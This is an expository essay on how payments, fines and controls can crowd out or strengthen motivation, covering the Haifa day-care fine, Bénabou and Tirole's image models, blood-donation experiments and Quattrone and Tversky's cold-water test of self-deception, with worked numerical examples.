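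Bénabou and Tirole also cite a survey by Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee of Swiss citizens living where the government was considering storing nuclear waste. Support fell by half when the question included an offer of public compensation. Residents may have inferred that the waste site was more dangerous than they had thought, though they may equally have disliked being offered what felt like a bribe.

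The Haifa fine fits Gneezy and Rustichini's own game better than it fits this model. A day-care manager knew better than the parents how much lateness she would tolerate, but she was unlikely to know better than they did how hard it was for them to leave work on time.

### Small payments and minimum requirements

In the 2003 model, a bonus works for as long as it is on offer. Gneezy and Rustichini (1998) found in *Pay Enough*, published in 2000 as *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, that a very small bonus may not. They gave 160 students at the University of Haifa 50 questions from a university admissions test, chosen so that success depended mostly on effort. Every student received 60 shekels for taking part. One group of 40 was offered nothing more, and the other three groups of 40 were offered 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer.

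Students offered 1 or 3 shekels per correct answer did best, and their averages were almost identical. Those offered a tenth of a shekel did worst, significantly worse than students offered nothing, though a perfect score would have added only 5 shekels to their 60. Gneezy and Rustichini conclude that mentioning money changes how people see the arrangement. Students who would otherwise feel that they owe the experimenter an honest effort may instead weigh the effort against the payment.

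Decision Science News, a website on decision research, carries an excerpt from a reanalysis that compares the difference between the groups with the variation within one of them. The median student gave 24 correct answers in the 0.1-shekel group and 37 in the 1-shekel group, a difference of 13. Within the 1-shekel group, the students a quarter and three-quarters of the way up the ranking were also 13 answers apart. The groups still differ, but with only 40 students in each, this much variation makes the size of the effect uncertain.

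The researchers also asked 53 other students to act as employers. Each would earn 1 shekel for every correct answer by a partner and could choose whether to pass on a tenth of it to the partner. The great majority wrongly thought the small payment would be the better incentive. In a separate experiment, secondary-school pupils collected money for charity door to door. According to a summary by Zviran, a pay consultancy, payment reduced the pupils' performance, but among those paid, higher pay brought better results.

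Dessi and Rustichini (2011) consider two explanations plausible and designed an experiment to compare them. Mentioning money may turn a favour into a trade, or students may take the offer as a sign that the test is hard or dull, as in Bénabou and Tirole's model. One difficulty with the second explanation is that, in the model, the larger of two equilibrium bonuses always produces more effort at the time. The explanation could still hold if students have learned elsewhere to be suspicious of paid tasks. One way to check would be to tell students that a computer had drawn their rate of pay at random, since they could then infer nothing about the test from the offer.

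"Pay enough or don't pay at all" is not a safe general rule. Dorner and Lancsar (2023), in *Don't pay the highly motivated too much*, contrast it with another rule from the same research, "pay, but not too much". They suggest that the two conflict because people start with different amounts of motivation, and that those who start with a lot have more of it to lose.

A principal can also leave pay alone and insist on a minimum. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Kosfeld and Falk, 2006) reports an experiment in which one player, the agent, chose how much to do for another, the principal. The principal could first impose a minimum or leave the choice free. A minimum rules out the lowest choices, so a purely selfish agent would do at least as much with one as without. Most agents did less when the principal imposed a minimum, and most of those who did less said they took it as a sign of distrust.

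As in Haifa, people responded to what they thought the measure meant. But the 2003 model requires the principal to have private knowledge about the task or the agent, and the principal in this game had none. The agent could learn from the minimum only how little she expected of him, and he may have held back out of resentment without thinking any less of the task.

The effect is less robust than the paper's fame might suggest. Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2011), in *Hidden Costs of Control*, repeated the low and medium minimums three times with 364 students. Their results largely conflicted with the original, because the hidden costs they found were mostly too small to matter much. When the costs are small, a principal loses little by imposing a minimum, and the relationships in these repetitions settled into low trust. Other experimenters have reproduced the original finding, so the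 size of the cost seems to vary between groups.

The harm from a limit also depends on how the principal imposes it. *Hidden Costs of Control Under Aligned Monetary Incentives* reports an experiment in which limits did less harm when they applied to all agents in advance than when a principal imposed them on one person. This supports the idea that agents react to a personal slight, since a rule for everybody reveals little about what the principal thinks of any one agent.

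### Holding out for a better offer

In *Playing 'Hard to Get'* (2014), Wendelin Schnedler and Christoph Vanberg doubt that children in the reward experiments learned anything about the task. In Warneken and Tomasello's experiment, toddlers who had received a toy for handing objects to an adult later helped less. Schnedler and Vanberg find it implausible that the toy taught them that picking things up is difficult or dangerous. They add that Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polania-Reyes reviewed economic experiments and found explanations of this kind consistent with only about a third of them. They also object to the idea that payment spoils the credit for a good deed, because the credit should return when the payment stops.

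In their account, the child enjoys helping as much as before, but she has learned that adults sometimes pay for help and that refusing may get them to pay again. Anton Suvorov had already found a similar motive when he extended Bénabou and Tirole's model to two periods. In his version, agents gain by seeming unmotivated because the next bonus will then be larger.

Schnedler and Vanberg's simplest model has two rounds. A child's liking for helping, θ, is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1, and the adult gains B each time the child helps. If the adult cannot pay, every child with a positive θ helps in both rounds. Suppose instead that the adult can offer a reward in the second round. A child who helped for nothing in the first round has shown that she enjoys it, so the adult offers her nothing. The adult offers B/3, up to a maximum of 1, to a child who refused.

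Suppose B is 1.5, so that the reward is 0.5. A child with θ = 0.3 gets 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 by helping in both rounds. If she refuses at first and then helps for the reward, she gets 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. She therefore refuses at first, as does every child whose liking lies between 0 and 0.5, and only the keenest still help straight away. The reward also persuades some children who mildly dislike helping. The expected amount of help over the two rounds stays the same, but the adult now has to reward some of it, and some comes from children who dislike giving it.

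In the other version, a child holds back to make her help scarce, as a monopolist restricts supply to keep the price up. Both versions predict that crowding out will be strongest when the person is hard to replace. A reward is more likely to backfire if a father wants his son in particular to tidy the room. If he only wants the room tidy and could pay the boy's sister to do it, the boy gains little by refusing. This prediction is useful because neither self-perception theory nor the informed-principal model makes it.

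The account is weaker where nobody can respond to the refusal. In Deci's puzzle experiment, the students knew they would not be paid for the third session and thought they were alone during the break. Reading a magazine instead of working on the puzzle could not have restored their pay. Schnedler and Vanberg reply that people may carry a habit of holding out into situations where it is pointless. This is possible but makes the theory hard to refute, because a habit could explain a refusal in any setting.

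The account also doesn't explain the Haifa results well. The day-care centres had never paid parents to be punctual, and parents who were fined would be unlikely to seek a reward by arriving late.

### When an incentive strengthens other motives

Incentives can also make people more willing to do what is asked of them, which economists call crowding in. Bénabou and Tirole expect it when principals prefer to offer rewards to people they think well of. Their example is an employee on a fixed salary whose firm puts her in charge of a new division and ties her pay to its results. She can infer from the offer that the firm trusts her, which should raise her confidence.

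The economist Samuel Bowles collected much of the wider evidence in his book *The Moral Economy*. It draws on experiments in many countries in which people play simple games that set private gain against the common good, sometimes with the power to fine or reward one another. Incentives most often crowded out public-spirited motives, but some strengthened them when players could discuss beforehand which conduct deserved punishment. An anonymous fine may feel like an attack, while one that people have agreed on expresses their own standard. Similarly, Judd Kessler and Stephen Leider found in 2012 that a minimum requirement often did not reduce effort when both sides had agreed on it.

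Bowles also reports a pattern across societies that seems to conflict with the idea that prices gradually reduce goodwill. People in market economies tended to cooperate more in these games than hunter-gatherers who live by sharing food. They were also more likely to respond to a fine as if they had consented to it, while people in less market-based societies more often took it as an insult and cooperated less. Bowles suggests that regular trade teaches people to trust strangers. But these comparisons are between whole societies, which differ in many ways besides their markets.

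More speculatively, the effect may depend on whether a person connects the incentive with the act or with herself. Psychologists distinguish guilt, the feeling of having done something bad, from shame, the feeling of being bad. Someone who feels guilty about a fine can put things right by behaving better next time, but someone who feels ashamed may give up or resent the people who fined her. Praise may work in a similar way. People may feel entitled to a lapse if they take a good deed as proof that they are good, and may carry on if they take it as a sign of what they care about. In a related finding by Ayelet Fishbach and Ravi Dhar, people persisted more when they saw a success as commitment to a goal than as progress towards it.

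The hypothesis fits the finding about prior discussion, because a group that discusses what to punish talks mainly about acts. But the games do not establish that shame causes other incentives to backfire. Guilt and shame may also be hard to separate in practice if people judge what they are like by what they do, as self-perception theory holds.

The notice in Haifa gave parents little reason for either feeling. It named nobody, did not mention the teacher who had to stay behind, and added the fine to the monthly bill. A better test would keep the fine at ten shekels and vary the wording of the notice. Some notices would describe the teacher's wait, others would criticise inconsiderate parents, and others would give only the charge.

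## Paying people to give blood

In his 1970 book *The Gift Relationship*, the British social researcher Richard Titmuss claimed that paying for blood could reduce the supply, because money would put off people who had been giving out of goodwill. Opponents of payment also feared that it would attract donors with infections such as hepatitis and give them a reason to hide their illness. *Economic Rewards to Motivate Blood Donations* (Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, 2013) notes that the World Health Organization and several national blood agencies had based their guidelines on this view for nearly 40 years.

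Economists such as Robert Solow and Kenneth Arrow were sceptical, and the early evidence did little to settle the matter. In a 1973 study mentioned by Bénabou and Tirole, William Upton found that money brought in new donors but reduced donations by people who had regularly given for free. Macis cautions in *When field studies diverge from lab experiments* that Upton mentioned the payment when he recruited people, which may have affected who agreed to take part.

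### Three offers to students in Gothenburg

Mellström and Johannesson (2008), in *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*, tested Titmuss's claim on 262 students in Sweden who had not given blood in the previous five years. New donors there must first pass a health examination, which took about half an hour including the bus ride to the hospital. The researchers randomly divided the students among three rooms. In one room, they did not mention payment. In another, they offered students 50 Swedish kronor (about $7) for completing the examination. In the third, students who completed it could keep the 50 kronor or give it to a children's cancer charity.

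| Offer | Women who agreed | Men who agreed | All students |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | 52% (28 of 54) | 29% (10 of 35) | 43% |
| 50 kronor | 30% (15 of 50) | 37% (13 of 35) | 33% |
| 50 kronor, to keep or give to charity | 53% (26 of 49) | 33% (13 of 39) | 44% |

Payment cut the share of women who agreed by almost half, and the charity option restored it. The men's answers hardly changed. Bénabou and Tirole quote slightly different figures, from an earlier draft with 238 students.

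If payment made no difference to women, a gap this large would appear by chance in about one in 40 such experiments. But Mellström and Johannesson had not planned to compare women with men, and a researcher who divides the results in enough ways will eventually find a striking subgroup. For all students together, the fall from 43 to 33 per cent could easily be chance. The evidence that women reacted differently from men is borderline. If the two sexes really reacted alike, a difference at least this large would appear about 7 per cent of the time, after adjusting for what the students were studying.

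The researchers also used agreement to an examination as a proxy for giving blood. The proxy seems reasonable, because 78 per cent of the suitable people examined at those sessions gave blood within a year, compared with 60 per cent in the county generally. For ethical reasons the researchers could not follow individual students, so they could not check whether those who took the money were as likely to donate afterwards as those who came unpaid.

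The charity option is the most useful evidence for choosing between explanations. If money only weakens the wish to do good, the option should not have increased volunteering, because a student who took the 50 kronor could give it to charity later. Students also learned nothing new from the option about the examination or the terms of the offer. It did let a donor show that she had not come for the money. But it also added a second good cause, and some women may have agreed partly to help children with cancer. The researchers could have measured the effect of the extra cause by adding a fourth room, where they gave 50 kronor to the charity for every volunteer and nobody could keep the money.

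### Three motives behind one visible act

In Bénabou and Tirole's 2006 model, a fee could put a donor off because it affects what an onlooker will later infer from her choice. She already knows her own motives when she chooses. In their 2003 model, by contrast, a person takes an offer of money as bad news about the task or her own ability.

Suppose she gives an amount a and receives a reward y for each unit. She chooses a to maximise

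(g + my)a − C(a) + μE[g | a, y] − νE[m | a, y]

In the first part, g is her generosity, meaning how much she values giving for its own sake or for the patients, and m is how much she values money. C(a) is the burden of giving, in time and discomfort. E[g | a, y] is an onlooker's estimate of her generosity after seeing how much she gave and what she received for it, and μ is how much she cares about that estimate. E[m | a, y] is how greedy she appears to the onlooker, and ν is how much she minds appearing greedy. The expression therefore contains the intrinsic motive, the extrinsic incentive and the image motive.

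Bénabou and Tirole set C(a) = ka²/2, which means that each further unit costs more than the last. The donor goes on giving until the cost of one more unit equals what she gains from it:

ka = g + my + r

where r is the improvement in her image from giving one more unit.

The onlooker knows the fee and how much of a burden giving is. In the simplest version, everyone cares equally about image, so he also knows r. He can therefore work out g + my from the amount she gave. If there is no fee, y is zero and the sum is her generosity, but when there is a fee, he can't tell how the sum divides, so a large one may come from a kind person or from one who likes money.

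His best guess depends on how widely people differ in each trait. If generosity and the value of money both follow bell curves and are unrelated, then

E[g | a, y] = average generosity + ρ(y) × (her sum − the average sum)

ρ(y) = 1/(1 + θ²y²)

Here θ is the spread of m across the population divided by the spread of g. The weight ρ(y) is the share of the variation in people's sums that comes from generosity. A larger fee increases the variation that comes from differences in how much people value money, so the share falls. With θ = 0.2, the weight is 1 when there is no fee, one half at y = 5 and one fifth at y = 10. A donor whose sum is 10 above average looks 10 units more generous than average when there is no fee, but only 2 units more at y = 10.

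Suppose for the moment that nobody minds looking greedy, so ν is zero. Giving one more unit raises the donor's sum by k and her apparent generosity by kρ(y), so r = kμρ(y). Substituting this into her choice and averaging over everyone gives the supply curve:

average amount given = (G + My)/k + μ/(1 + θ²y²)

where G is average generosity and M the average value of money. The first term rises with the fee, as in an ordinary labour market. The second falls, because each act of giving earns less credit.

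### What happens as the fee rises

Bénabou and Tirole draw the curve for k = 1, G = 4, M = 3 and θ = 0.2, with several values of μ. The units are arbitrary, and the numbers illustrate the model rather than describe a real blood service. The table shows the results of these values for an image weight of 36, and the total for a weight of 20.

| Fee, y | Weight on generosity | Direct motives, 4 + 3y | Image motive, μ = 36 | Total given, μ = 36 | Total given, μ = 20 |
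|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 4 | 36.0 | 40.0 | 24.0 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 7 | 34.6 | 41.6 | 26.2 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 13 | 26.5 | 39.5 | 27.7 |
| 6 | 0.41 | 22 | 14.8 | 36.8 | 30.2 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 34 | 7.2 | 41.2 | 38.0 |

With the higher image weight, a very small fee increases the supply slightly because it hardly affects the onlooker's guess. The supply then falls as the fee rises from about 1.2 to about 5.9, and any fee between 2.7 and 9.3 brings in less blood than no fee. Above 9.3, the money outweighs the lost credit. A blood service that tried a fee of 6 and then gave up on fees would miss that a fee of 12 brings in more blood than no fee.

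With an image weight of 20, supply rises throughout. The credit still shrinks, but never fast enough to cancel the effect of the money. With these numbers, supply falls over some range only if the image weight exceeds about 23. The model therefore predicts partial crowding out in general, and a net loss of donations only where people care a great deal about how they look.

Bénabou and Tirole see a striking match between their model and the Gothenburg results if women, on average, put more weight than men on being seen, or seeing themselves, as caring. In the model, such a group gives more when there is no fee and responds less favourably to one. Greater generosity alone would explain why more women than men agreed without payment, but not why fewer women agreed when payment was offered. The match is only approximate, because if the groups differ only in that weight, the more image-conscious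 group always gives more, whereas fewer women than men agreed when offered payment. That 7-point difference could well be due to chance.

A fee also changes who gives. In the version of the model where people choose only whether to give, those attracted by a fee value money more than average and care less about the cause than existing donors do. If the credit people get for giving falls far enough, some public-spirited people who have little use for the money stop giving. The number of donors can stay the same if new donors replace those who leave, so a blood service that only counted donors would see no effect.

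Small fees can reduce supply in another way if people mind looking greedy. The supply curve then has an extra term, −νθ²y/(1 + θ²y²). With k = 1, G = 3, M = 1, an image weight of 1 on each trait, and θ = 2 (so that people differ much more in their love of money than in their generosity), average supply is 4.0 with no fee, 3.0 at a fee of 0.5 and 4.6 at a fee of 2. Supply falls at first because any fee makes giving a sign of wanting the money, whereas unpaid giving is no evidence about greed either way.

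Outside a laboratory, this change of meaning happens at a fee above zero. A donor who gives up an hour's wages to attend still makes a sacrifice if the fee is less than those wages. Bénabou and Tirole therefore expect the sharpest fall around the point where the fee covers the value of people's time, and suggest that experimenters use rewards and costs of that size.

### The donor's later self as the onlooker

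In Bénabou and Tirole's other reading of these formulas, the onlooker is the donor herself some time later, when she has forgotten her motives. She then applies the same weight, 1/(1 + θ²y²), to what she did. In the worked case, a fee of 10 means that she, like another onlooker, gives generosity only a fifth of the weight it would have had without the fee. This quantifies the overjustification effect that psychologists had described.

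The image weights then mean something different. With a social audience, μ depends on how many people hear about the donation and for how long, whereas with a self-image motive it depends on how likely the donor is to forget her original feelings. If she always remembered them, both image terms would disappear. In the worked case, she would then give 4 + 3y on average, and a fee could only increase that amount.

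The equations are the same whether people care about how others see them or how they see themselves, so the Gothenburg results fit both explanations. Students ticked their answers on a form and could not talk to one another, but classmates could still see who had volunteered, because those who declined left the room while those who agreed stayed and then took a bus to the hospital together. Everyone in a room had also received the same offer. A woman who declined the 50 kronor might have wanted to avoid looking mercenary to her classmates or to herself.

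Bénabou and Tirole also show that people may never turn down a reward, even in public, because a refusal can look like a bid for admiration. They prove this for a special case in which some people care nothing about image and others care about little else. The charity option in Gothenburg fits this result poorly, since 29 of the 39 students who agreed under that option gave their fee away. A possible reason is that passing money to sick children looks less like showing off than handing it back to the hospital would.

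### Effort in public and in private

If people want credit from others, they should do more when others can see them, and payment should have the least effect then. Switzerland provided an early hint that visibility matters when it introduced postal voting, which made voting easier but also hid who had voted. Bénabou and Tirole cite Patricia Funk's finding that overall turnout did not rise and that it fell in small communes, where neighbours would presumably have noticed who went to the polls.

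Dan Ariely, Anat Bracha and Stephan Meier published a more direct test in 2009. They asked 161 Princeton undergraduates to press two keys alternately for up to five minutes, and each pair of presses earned money for a charity. The rate started at one cent a pair and fell as the student went on. The researchers randomly chose some students to also earn the same amount for themselves. At the end, students in the public condition had to tell the others which charity they had worked for, how much they had raised and whether they had also earned money for themselves. In the private condition, students' effort stayed anonymous.

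For charities that students thought their fellow students approved of, those without personal pay completed an average of 548 pairs in private and 822 in public. With personal pay, the averages were 740 in private and 702 in public. Pay therefore raised effort by about a third in private but had no detectable effect in public, where the drop could be due to chance. The difference between these two effects was statistically significant. A limit on speed doesn't explain the lack of a detectable increase in public, since 26 other students who could earn large bonuses averaged 1,290 pairs.

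People might also press harder in front of others to look good at pressing keys. To check this, the researchers assigned some students to the National Rifle Association, an American gun-rights group that most Princeton undergraduates did not support. Without personal pay, students did little for this unpopular cause and did about the same in public as in private, so they were probably not trying to show off their keyboard skills. However, the image account also predicts that students would work less for an unpopular cause when others would hear about it, and they did not. Some may have felt obliged to do a minimum for the experimenter.

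A similar trial on exercise bikes at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave a weaker version of the same result. Pay added about half a mile to the distance people cycled in a private room and nothing in the main gym. But the researchers paid people only in the later weeks of the campaign, so those who volunteered for pay may have differed from the earlier volunteers.

These experiments support the claim that payment weakens a social-image motive. They offer less support for the self-image reading, under which payment should also have reduced the credit students gave themselves in private. The overall gain could hide some loss of that kind. Five minutes of key-pressing may also reveal too little about students to matter to their self-image, whereas people may remember giving blood for years.

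Publicity has limits as an incentive in Bénabou and Tirole's model. If some people care more about their image than others, greater publicity makes onlookers suspect that a donor gave blood to be admired. At high levels of publicity, the total image motive grows only with the cube root of publicity, so eight times the publicity at most doubles the motive. A blood service can expect medals for regular donors to encourage donation, but publicizing the medals more widely will have a diminishing effect.

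### Rewards at real blood drives

Economists had also begun to study rewards at working blood services. Macis describes a review he wrote with Nicola Lacetera and Robert Slonim of field studies in Switzerland, Italy, the United States and Argentina. Of the 19 rewards studied, from T-shirts and $5 gift cards to a paid day off work, 18 increased donations. The exception was a free cholesterol test, which people in earlier surveys had named as one of the rewards they would like most. Within a study, more valuable rewards had larger effects. Freakonomics' *Is Paying for Blood a Good Idea After All?* quotes a passage of the review that reports no effect on safety for the 15 rewards with safety data.

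*Rewarding Altruism* describes Lacetera, Macis and Slonim's largest experiment, which involved nearly 100,000 people. Those who heard about a reward were more likely to donate, and brought others with them. Some donors also changed where and when they gave, and donations dipped briefly after the offer ended. Blattman's *Markets in bloody everything* quotes a related finding from the same researchers' study of nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives. Rewards increased donations, but a substantial part of the increase came from people who left neighbouring drives that had no rewards.

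The count at a single drive can therefore be misleading even when every donation is genuine. Suppose a drive with gift cards collects 20 more units than usual, but 8 come from people who would otherwise have given in the next town. The organiser sees a gain of 20, while the region's hospitals gain 12. This difference involves neither crowding out nor cheating, and the organiser would need figures from the next town to notice it. After allowing for all these effects, Lacetera and colleagues still found a benefit from the rewards.

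Large rewards seem to work particularly well. In Italy, giving donors a paid day off raised annual donations by 40 per cent, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *Economic incentives increase blood donations with no safety effects, says UTM research*. *The Effects of Information, Social and Economic Incentives*, by Iajya, Lacetera and colleagues, tested all three approaches in Argentina and found that only the more valuable economic rewards increased donations. The failure of the social incentives is some evidence against the idea that image is donors' main motive.

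Macis suggests several reasons why these results differ so much from earlier ones. Donors at real drives did not know they were in a study, so they may have worried less about how they looked. Organisers presented the rewards as thanks rather than payment. They also usually gave the rewards to anyone who turned up, so people who were ineligible to donate had less reason to lie about their health.

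The first two reasons fit the 2006 model, and its formula suggests another. A reward reduces the credit donors get for generosity because people vary in how much they want it, and θ captures that variation. Almost nobody wants a T-shirt badly, so a donor who gets one is not suspected of giving blood for it. Bénabou and Tirole think this is why charities give away mugs and umbrellas. If θ were 0.05 instead of 0.2 in the worked case, a reward of 6 would bring in about 55 units instead of 36.8.

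The field results count against Titmuss's prediction that rewards reduce the blood supply. They don't rule out a role for image, because a reward could reduce the credit donors get for giving and still increase donations overall. But the model would also fit almost any total, since small tokens leave the credit intact and large rewards outweigh its loss. If the model is right, the steady rise in donations with the value of the reward suggests that most of these donors were on a curve like the one for an image weight of 20.

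The 2006 model also implies that a temporary reward should do no lasting damage, because a donation earns full credit again as soon as there is no fee to explain it. The review found no lasting fall in donations after rewards ended. *Time for Blood* (Lacetera and Macis, 2012) even found that donors in the paid-leave scheme kept giving more often after they were no longer eligible for it. The model does not predict this increase, and habit seems a likely explanation.

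One finding from the Red Cross experiment counts against the self-image explanation. Marginal Revolution's *Rewarding Altruism* (2011) points out that donors who received a surprise gift card after giving blood were less likely to give again. Because they did not expect the card, they should still have credited themselves for the first donation, and a surprise certificate did not reduce the nursery-school children's motivation. The result is easier to explain if people hold out for a better offer, since a donor who has received one card has a reason to wait for another.

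### Whether other people mind the payment

The 2006 model assumes that seeming interested in a reward is always embarrassing. *Social Norms Offer Explanation for Inconsistent Effects of Incentives on Prosocial Behavior* (Graf, Merz and colleagues, 2021) argues that this depends on the reward and the country. It adds a number between −1 and 1 to represent how people regard someone who acts for a particular reward. If the number is negative, the new model works much like the original. If it is positive, a donor gains standing by accepting the reward, and the reward strengthens the image motive.

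Graf and colleagues tested the idea on survey answers from about 26,000 people in 28 European countries, nearly four in ten of whom had given blood. People were generally more willing to accept time off work for donors than money. Where employers or blood services offered time off, people were more likely to have donated if their country's norm favoured it. The researchers did not find this interaction for money. People were more likely to have donated where the norm favoured payment, whether or not their country paid donors, and less likely to have donated in countries that did pay.

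Graf and colleagues conclude that norms explain why the effects of both kinds of reward vary, but their results support this better for time off than for money. The direction of cause is also unclear, since a country may start paying because it has too few donors. Someone who last gave blood 30 years ago may also have done so under different rules.

Bénabou and Tirole argue that the credit for doing something depends on how many people do it, because onlookers compare the average generosity of those who take part with that of those who don't. Suppose four people have generosity 10, 3, 2 and 1. If only the first gives blood, the gap between the averages is 8. If a reward brings in the second, the gap falls to 5, and giving earns less credit. With generosity 10, 9, 8 and 1, the same change widens the gap from 4 to 5, because staying away now looks worse.

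A reward therefore tends to reduce the honour of doing a rare good deed and increase the shame of neglecting a common duty. Fewer than one person in ten gives blood in rich countries, according to Macis, so honour probably matters more than shame here. If so, donors' concern for their image should make rewards for giving blood less effective, though not necessarily ineffective.

### Donations above the rewarded amount in Senegal

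A field study that only records a rise in donations cannot show how much larger the rise would have been without crowding out. Lancker, Iyer and colleagues (2025), in *Do private incentives crowd out public good donations?*, dealt with this by rewarding donations only up to a threshold. They gave 2,058 people in rural Senegal real money and let them donate some of it to a public good in two games, one with a private reward for donating and one without. Everyone played both, in random order.

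Someone who gives more than the reward threshold earns nothing extra for anything above it, so the reward should not discourage that extra giving unless it changes how the person feels about giving. Lancker and colleagues compare this to paying blood donors for one donation a year and seeing what happens to the second. Among people who gave more than the threshold in the unrewarded game, average donations were 13 per cent lower in the rewarded one. The drop was greatest among the most generous people and among those with more wealth and education.

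Most of the drop came from people who played the rewarded game second. Lancker and colleagues argue that this rules out regression to the mean, which would appear in either order. But people may have taken the threshold as a hint about how much was enough. Those who saw it in the first game could have followed the hint in both games, while those who saw it in the second would have cut their donations only in that game, which matches the results. A general tendency to give less in a second game would also exaggerate the drop in that order. A group that played the unrewarded game twice would show how much of the drop came from playing again.

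Lancker and colleagues attribute the drop to a weaker "warm glow", the private satisfaction of giving. They distinguish this from Bénabou and Tirole's account, which they describe as being about reputation. The distinction is less clear if that account also covers self-image, because the satisfaction of having been generous may be what a reward reduces.

### Separating self-image from social image

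Two experiments by Jason Dana and colleagues suggest that people care about how they look both to themselves and to others. In the first, which Bénabou and Tirole cite, people could choose whether to find out how their decisions affected someone else. Many who would otherwise have been generous chose not to know and then acted selfishly. Not knowing mainly protected their own opinion of themselves. In the second, which Mellström and Johannesson cite, people could divide $10 with a stranger or take $9 and leave, in which case the stranger would never learn that there had been money to divide. About 30 per cent took the $9. Anyone who cared only about money would have stayed and kept the $10, so these people seem to have paid a dollar to avoid disappointing the stranger.

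Neither experiment attached a payment to a good deed. An experiment on blood donation could do this, and could vary separately who learns of the donation and who learns of the fee. Suppose a donor's friends hear that she gave blood but cannot know that she was paid. The fee cannot hurt her reputation, so on the social-image account it can only encourage her. On the self-image account it can still put her off, because she knows she was paid. Bénabou and Tirole likewise say that taking a reward secretly does not help a person's self-image and may damage it.

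The researchers could also keep the donation secret from everyone the donor knows and have a machine offer the fee, to reduce any wish to impress the staff. If the fee still lowered donations, social image would be an unlikely reason. Self-image would be a more likely one, although the donor might also resent the offer or take it as a sign that giving blood is unpleasant. Letting her give the fee to charity in secret would help to distinguish these explanations, because it would restore her good opinion of herself without changing how unpleasant she expects giving blood to be.

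A test of memory would be more specific to the self-image account. Researchers could ask donors to record, just before they decide, how much they want to help and how much they want the money, and promise to send them the record a year later. If Bénabou and Tirole are right that people infer their motives from their actions because they forget the motives themselves, the promise should make a fee less harmful, since donors will later have better evidence than the fact that they were paid. If people lack access to their motives even when they choose, as Prelec and Bodner suggest, they will learn little from the record and the promise should not reduce the harm.

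## Holding an arm in cold water for good news about one's heart

The self-image motive is hard to isolate in blood donors because giving blood also helps patients. A cleaner test would use an act that is a sign of something good but has no benefit itself. Quattrone and Tversky (1984) created such an act in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* by inventing a painful medical test.

### A false test of the heart

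According to the Stanford University News Service, the researchers told student volunteers that they were studying how rapid changes in temperature affect heart rate after exercise. Each of the 38 students kept a forearm in a chest of circulating cold water until he could no longer bear it. The researchers then told the students that some people are born with a type of heart that leads to poorer health and an earlier death. They told half the students that a healthy heart makes people more tolerant of cold after exercise, and the other half that it makes them less tolerant. The students then rode an exercise bike for about a minute and put their arms back in the water.

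Most students' tolerance changed in the direction they believed indicated a healthy heart. Students in the first group tended to keep their arm in the water longer than before, and those in the second tended to take it out sooner, though their hearts had not changed. A doctor who believed the story and relied on the second immersion would have judged too many hearts healthy in both groups.

Telling the two groups opposite stories makes this a strong design, because numbness, tiredness or practice would have changed both groups' times in the same direction, and a student who only wanted to look tough would not have given up sooner.

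PsyBlog's *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023) reports that 29 of the 38 students denied trying to change their result and nine admitted it. About 60 per cent of those who denied it thought they had the healthier heart, compared with 20 per cent of those who admitted it. Tversky later called denial an essential step towards believing the good news. The figures fit this, but the 20 per cent represents only about two people. Confidence could also have come before denial, since students who felt sure their hearts were healthy had less reason to examine what they had done.

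Quattrone and Tversky's second experiment used the same idea to explain why people vote even though one vote almost never decides an election. According to Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, a set of student notes, 315 students imagined supporting one of two parties with four million supporters each, in a country with four million independents. Some read that the independents would decide the election, and others that the party with the higher turnout would win. More students in the second group said they would vote. A single vote had the same influence in both cases, but a student in the second group could take her own decision as a sign that millions of people like her would vote too. Answers about an imaginary election are weaker evidence than a change in how long people endure pain.

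### The pleasure of good news

Prelec and Bodner turned this kind of behaviour into a mathematical model. It concerns a trait, θ, that a person cares about but can discover only through what she does. She chooses an action x to maximise

u(x, θ) + λ Σ V(t)[f(t | x) − f(t)]

The first part, outcome utility, is the ordinary utility she gets from the action and its consequences, given the trait she really has. The second part, diagnostic utility, is the pleasure or pain of what the action reveals about her, multiplied by a weight λ. For each trait t she might have, f(t) is the probability she gives it before acting, f(t | x) is the probability she gives it afterwards, and V(t) is how pleased she would be to learn she has it. The sum is therefore the rise or fall in her opinion of herself.

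In the cold-water test, ordinary utility is mainly discomfort, and diagnostic utility is relief or worry about the heart. If λ, the weight on diagnostic utility, is zero, a student takes her arm out when the pain outweighs her wish to do as the experimenter asked. The self-image version of Bénabou and Tirole's payment model has a term similar to diagnostic utility.

The prediction depends on how she updates f(t) to f(t | x). On the face-value reading, she interprets her action as if she had not been trying to get good news. On what Prelec and Bodner call the true reading, she allows for that motive, as she would if she were judging a stranger. Suppose she gives 25 cents to charity in order to feel generous. On the face-value reading, she takes the gift as proof that she is generous and enjoys feeling so. On the true reading, she realises that someone who cared nothing for the poor would also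 give 25 cents to feel generous, so the gift is only weak evidence of her generosity.

### More effort and nothing learned

Suppose the story about the two hearts were true, and a student in the first group were equally likely to have a healthy heart or a weak one. She can take her arm out now or hold on for another 20 seconds. Holding on is worth +1 to her if her heart is healthy, because it is bearable and the experimenter asked her to do it, and −2 if her heart is weak. Taking her arm out is worth 0 in either case. Her diagnostic utility is λ times the change in the probability she assigns to having a healthy heart.

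A student who did not care about the news would hold on only if her heart were healthy, and the test would be perfectly accurate. Now let λ be 6, and suppose her heart is weak. On the face-value reading, holding on raises the probability from one half to 1, and taking her arm out lowers it to 0:

holding on: −2 + 6 × ½ = +1

taking her arm out: 0 − 6 × ½ = −3

She holds on and wrongly concludes that her heart is healthy.

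On the true reading, she knows that a student with a weak heart would also hold on. Holding on therefore tells her nothing, and the probability stays at one half. Taking her arm out would still look like proof of a weak heart, since students with weak hearts find holding on harder:

holding on: −2 + 6 × 0 = −2

taking her arm out: 0 − 6 × ½ = −3

She holds on again and suffers for another 20 seconds. Her opinion of her heart is the same as before, but giving up would have been worse. The table shows the results for three weights.

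| Weight on the news, λ | Face value: weak-hearted students who hold on | Face value: belief in a healthy heart after holding on | True reading: weak-hearted students who hold on | True reading: belief in a healthy heart after holding on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 100% | none | 100% |
| 3 | all | 100% | half | 67% |
| 6 | all | 100% | all | 50% |

On the true reading, the test becomes less informative when students care more about the news, even though more of them hold on. The extra effort also cannot improve students' average opinion of their hearts, because accurate beliefs about a group must average out to the truth. It is therefore a pure loss unless it has some benefit of its own, as jogging does.

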